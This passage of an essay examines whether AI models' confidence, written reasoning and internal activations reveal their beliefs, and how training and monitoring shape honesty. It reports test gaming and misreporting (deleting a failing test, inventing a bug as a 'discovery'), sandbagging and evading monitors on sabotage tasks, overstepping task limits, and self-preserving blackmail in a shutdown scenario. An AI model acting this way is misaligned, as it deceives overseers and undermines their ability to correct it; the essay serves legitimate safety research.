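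He argues on engineering grounds that large networks store many abilities in the same connections, so retraining a network to remove an old habit can damage its other abilities. It is easier to leave the network alone and add a small part that makes its output acceptable. He compares this to low-rank adaptation, in which developers freeze a model's original weights and train a small number of additional ones. On this view, it was easier for evolution to add an ability to lie well than to rebuild the underlying impulses.

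The comparison explains less than it seems to. El and Zou, like Howe and Carroll, used low-rank adaptation, which in both experiments changed what the models did as well as how they justified it. El and Zou added the extra weights throughout the network's working parts, not in a layer on top that handles public relations. Kulkarni calls hypocrisy a computational necessity, but Wen and colleagues improved a model's actual answers by rewarding correct ones. A reader of the essay also objects that a creature can learn to restrain an impulse without any special layer, as an aggressive wolf pup does after a larger wolf beats it.

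A better argument for the separation is that training can reward actions and reports separately. Suppose a coding agent earns one reward when all the tests pass and another when the customer likes its report. If it deletes a test that keeps failing, a report that it "tidied up the test suite" will probably please the customer more than the truth, and neither reward requires the report to be accurate. One network can write both the code and the report, so the separation doesn't need two modules.

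*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) presents evidence that a model's explanation can fail to reflect how it reached its answer. When multiple-choice questions included hints, models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity from before it wrote any reasoning could predict this as well as another model that read the whole explanation. Some of what produced the answer was therefore probably present before the explanation began.

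The separation is limited when a problem is too hard to solve in one step. The model may then need the written steps to reach the answer, and would get it wrong if it wrote a convenient story instead. Howe and Carroll note that their own tasks did not need written reasoning. The separation also does not determine what the explanation favours. Depending on what training has rewarded, it may flatter the model, but it may just as easily flatter the customer or justify a hinted answer.

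A false explanation can be an ordinary error rather than self-deception. This is the case if the process that writes the explanation has no access to the real cause of the action and guesses wrong. Self-deception in Pinker's sense also requires some part of the mind to withhold the truth from the rest. Mirtaheri and Belkin's classifier shows that traces of the real cause can exist inside a model, but it doesn't show that anything in the model keeps them from the process that writes the explanation.

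## Readable signs of belief in AI systems

Mirtaheri and Belkin's classifier shows that a language model can have features that vary with what it has registered, even though it has no face. Yudkowsky's third condition also requires such a feature to be hard to fake and visible to whoever judges the speaker. During training, the judge is whatever produces the score, so a feature can create the pressure Yudkowsky described only if it affects the score.

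In place of facial expressions, the most plausible signs of what an AI model believes are its stated confidence, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the activity inside its network.

### Stated confidence

Researchers usually assess stated confidence by its calibration. They collect many answers, group them by the confidence the model gave, and count how many in each group are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, its confidence was 30 points too high. By this measure, the copies of Ministral that debated arithmetic were off by nearly 84 points.

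Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with the truth, so it doesn't show what the model believes. A model may write "90%" because it expects to be right or because confident answers have received higher scores. Writing "90%" takes no more effort than writing "60%", so a false number can't be detected from signs of strain, as a person's lie might be.

Training scores this sign directly, because the number is part of the answer. Let p be the real chance that an answer is right, r the confidence the model states, and x the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose the score rewards confidence with a weight a and penalises inaccuracy with a weight b:

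score = ar − b(r − x)²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, r, equals p + a/(2b), where p is its chance of being right. If the score rewards only accuracy (a = 0), the best r equals p. If a is 0.2 and b is 1, a model whose answers are right 60% of the time does best to state 70%. It may privately put the chance at 60% and exaggerate, or it may really expect 70%, since both get the same score. A reader who knew about the inflation could still subtract ten percentage points. But if the score ignores accuracy (b = 0), the model does best to state 100% every time, so its stated confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right.

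### Written reasoning

Developers often use a second model, called a monitor, to check a reasoning model's chain of thought (its intermediate steps) for signs of trouble. In December 2025, OpenAI defined "monitorability" as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive.

A model's reasoning steps can show what it has understood. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in simulated computer networks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but went beyond them anyway. Someone who saw only its actions could have thought it had misunderstood those limits. But a model's reasoning can leave things out, such as the hints in Mirtaheri and Belkin's questions.

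Until recently, this sign seemed hard to fake. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers gave models rules for their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome", and counted how often the models complied. Most did so less than 10% of the time, although they followed rules for their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

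Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Financial Express, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. However, being able to avoid a word does not mean that a model is hiding a belief. OpenAI's researchers cautioned, according to Inc. Russia, that this ability does not prove an intention to deceive, and that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

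OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) offers more direct evidence, concluding that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The testers found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. Financial Express reports that in some successful simulated attacks, the model wrote no reasoning at all. Astra seems to have escaped notice more by leaving information out than by writing a false account. Leaving information out should be harder on tasks that need long reasoning.

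These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would produce fewer flags, but so would less readable reasoning if the flags depended on it. For example, if a monitor that catches 80 of 100 violations became half as effective, it would raise only 40 flags for the same 100 violations. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved in its other tests, so the drop in flags probably isn't all due to less readable reasoning, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm that.

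### Activity inside the network

A researcher might build a probe by showing a model thousands of true and false statements and recording its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The researcher then trains a small classifier on the activations to separate the true statements from the false ones, and tests it on new statements. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about which statements are true, but the model may not use that information. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of probes in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and add that each probe measures only the concept the researcher chose.

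Their own method, the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled examples. It estimates how small changes in activity at one layer of the network affect what the model says then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. For activity h, it computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here J is the average effect of activity at that layer on activity at the last layer, norm rescales the result, and W and softmax turn it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it produces them.

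Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens. When they replaced the part of the model's activity for soccer with the part for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then repeated the experiment with broader representations of such concepts, splitting each into the part the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest, although the readable part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance. These experiments show that the lens picks up activity that drives the model's reports, but they don't measure how often it would catch a lie.

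Some of their case studies come closer to that. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 answered questions with no correct answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers then forced its answer to begin with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. The lens picked up a conflict that the model's words did not show, though the conflict was about a preference and not a fact.

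The model partly controls this activity. When Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. Keeping a thought out was harder. In a test with 40 concepts, the model copied the sentence perfectly every time, but the concept it had been told not to think about nearly always appeared in the lens. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of these trials. Similarly, most people find it easier to produce a smile than to keep alarm from showing on their faces.

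The lens might not detect a falsehood that a model can produce without deliberate thought, just as a person who has told the same lie for years may show no strain. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do a great deal of automatic processing outside the activity the lens reads, and they warn that the lens might miss well-practised misbehaviour.

### What the training score depends on

If people read a sign of an AI system's beliefs but never score it, the sign exerts no selection pressure. For example, a coding agent might fail at its task and have to write a report. Admitting the failure earns 4 points, and a claim of success that the grader accepts earns 10. If the grader can check for a problem, it detects it 80% of the time and then deducts 10 points instead of awarding any. An agent that sincerely believes it succeeded also loses 1 point because it makes worse decisions later.

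| What the grader can check | Admitting failure | Lying | Sincere mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither belief nor truth | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Whether the agent believes its claim | 4 | −6 | 9 |
| Whether the claim is true | 4 | −6 | −7 |

Sincere error does best only in the second row, where the grader can tell a liar from a believer but not whether the believer is right, as with the tribe choosing a chief. Lying does best in the first row, and honesty in the last. Training a model against a lie detector may therefore make it honest, or may only produce falsehoods that the detector misses.

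Developers also have reason to keep signs of belief out of the score so that the signs stay useful for monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 in which OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A developer that follows this rule leaves out the part of Yudkowsky's condition that matters for selection, even if its monitors read all of the reasoning. Stated confidence is then the only one of the three signs that graders routinely see, and it is the easiest to fake.

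OpenAI has not always kept to this rule. It disclosed that graders could see the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. If the analysis is right, accidentally exposing reasoning to graders does not necessarily make it a less reliable sign of belief, but that is weak reassurance about training that deliberately scores the reasoning.

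A readable sign of belief can disappear even if it isn't scored. Inc. Russia's account of OpenAI's research attributes the decline in readable reasoning from GPT-5 to Astra partly to models' growing ability to solve hard problems without detailed notes, and partly to design decisions, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A score that rewards short reasoning would remove evidence of a model's beliefs along with other reasoning, even if no grader punished the model for honesty.

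Training can also change internal activity that no grader reads. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks to ask, for example, what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained it only on answers that reflected on ethical principles. They then asked it, without such interruptions, to summarise the progress of an agent that had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real). Words such as "honestly" and "truth" also became more prominent in the lens. When the researchers removed the activity behind these words, dishonesty rose to 0.22.

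In that experiment, the inner words and the behaviour improved together, and removing the words showed that they had contributed to the improvement in behaviour. Still, training on what a model would say about itself can change what a reader finds inside it, so an auditor who finds "honest" in the lens should run the same removal test before taking it as evidence of honesty.

Developers can also select models, though more weakly than training does, by choosing which ones to keep. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers that read internal activity at every token a model produces and send possible problems to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Even if these alerts didn't enter the training score,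 a company that trained ten versions of a model and released the one with the fewest alerts would be selecting on the sign. Choosing one version out of ten is far less selection than the enormous number of adjustments made in training.

Such choices could also favour models that are easy to read. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If reviewers reject models whose reasoning has become hard to follow, they act like breeders who keep only animals with expressive faces. That would help keep a model's reasoning readable as a sign of what it believes, but would not prevent sincere mistakes, because a model can be easy to read and still be wrong.

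The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further. He wants developers to agree to limit how capable their models become until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading the models' reasoning.

### Separating belief from statement

Suppose a model gives customers an estimate of 90% for its chance of fixing a certain kind of software fault, when its real success rate is 60%. The model may still have an accurate belief about its ability despite this biased claim. A researcher can look for that belief in the model's private reports, its choices and the activity of its neural network.

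Schwardmann and van der Weele paid people for accurate private reports. A €3 payment gives a language model no incentive, but a researcher can ask it the question in a separate conversation, with no customer to persuade, and tell it that only accuracy counts. The researcher can score the answer with the quadratic penalty used for stated confidence, because the model scores best by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Training the model on this score may correct the belief being measured, so the researcher should take the first measurement before any such training.

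The model may also treat a private question as a public test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed the activity behind these words. A model told that nobody is judging it may therefore still answer as if it were being judged.

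Researchers can check a model's confidence through its choices, without relying on its self-reports. After the model proposes a fix, they can offer it a choice between ten points if the fix works and a lottery that gives ten points with a known probability. A model trying to earn points should choose the lottery when that probability is higher than its own estimate that the fix will work. Owens and colleagues found that people prefer to be in control. A similar preference should matter less here than in a choice between doing the task and handing it over, because the model has already done the work.

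| Public claim | Private report | Switches to lottery above | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | Accurate belief, exaggerated claim |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Inflated belief |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Accurate estimate guides choices, inflated one guides words |

The pattern in the last row resembles self-deception in Pinker's sense, but it could also result from a habit of writing "90%" that is unconnected to the model's choices. To rule that out, a researcher would need evidence that something in the model keeps the accurate estimate out of its reports.

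Internal measures can help if the researcher develops them on unrelated material. A probe trained on the model's claims about its own ability might learn only to recognise boasting. The researcher would learn more by training the probe on neutral facts, such as whether a city is a capital, and confirming that it works on other claims about programs before applying it to the claim about software faults. Changing the activity that the probe reads should also change the model's reports and choices. If it doesn't, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use.

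A model that overestimates its own fixes may overestimate other models' fixes just as much. To check, the researcher should repeat the tests with another model's fixes, matched for success rate and with the same record available. If the model's estimate for those is also 90%, it is overconfident about software fixes in general. Its belief is observer-biased only to the extent that it overestimates its own fixes more than the other model's.

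### Whether models have beliefs

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs to measure. One might object that it only continues text, and that its claims belong to whichever character it is writing. GPT-4o's ratings of the same medical chatbot depended partly on which name the prompt gave it, and a person whose opinion changed so easily would hardly seem to have one. On this view, a model cannot sincerely overrate itself, because it has no opinion of its own.

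One reply is to define belief by what it does. A thermometer has a state that varies with the temperature, but that state only moves a pointer. A person who believes it is cold can mention it, put on a sweater and bring in the plants. If a state in a model responds to evidence and guides many different reports and choices, it plays much the same role as a belief, whether or not the model is conscious. The readable activity that Gurnee and colleagues studied has some of this flexibility. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

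This partly answers the objection. A model can have France in mind without believing anything about it, and the lens only lists words, without showing how they fit together. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 was inventing a bug, but also when Opus 4.5 was reading search results that someone else had fabricated. A list containing "my", "answer" and "wrong" might come from a model that doubts its answer or from one that has just rejected that doubt. A researcher has to test what the model does next to tell which.

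Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence relevant to the comparison with a novel. When Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to play one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in the lens at the start of its turn, but not when the prompt identified it as Claude. The network's internal activity therefore differs in some way between playing a part and speaking as usual. The same check would be useful in the identity-swap experiments. If "fictional" appeared when a model praised Kingo under that name, role-play would be a more likely explanation for the praise.

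The functional definition also allows for biases that involve no belief. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, although the word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. A model that grades essays might similarly favour a familiar style without representing the essay as its own or as better than the others. Searching for a false belief would not reveal that bias.
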